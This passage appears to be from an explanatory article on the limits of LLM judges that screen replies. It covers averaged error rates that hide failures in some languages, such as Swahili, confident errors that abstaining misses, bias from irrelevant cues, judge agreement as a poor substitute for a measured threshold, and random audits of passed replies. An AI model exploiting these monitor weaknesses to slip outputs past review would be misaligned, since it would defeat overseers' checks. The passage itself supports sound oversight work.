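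These limits hold only if new cases resemble the labelled ones, and only on average. A judge can stay below a 5% error rate overall and still be wrong about most requests in Swahili. Abstaining also doesn't prevent mistakes that the judge makes confidently, like Jev's. Lukassen and colleagues found that irrelevant cues mostly changed verdicts that the typed decision models were already unsure of, so abstaining would avoid some bias. But giving accurate probabilities on ordinary cases did not protect models from this bias.

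Agreement among judges is a poor substitute for a measured threshold. When all nine of Kohli's judges gave the same answer, they were still wrong 9% of the time.

Staff should also read a random sample of the replies that the judge passes, since they would otherwise see only the ones it rejects. If they read 100 passed replies a week, a rise from one wrong promise to three could be chance, but if it lasts for several weeks, the company should run the full test again.
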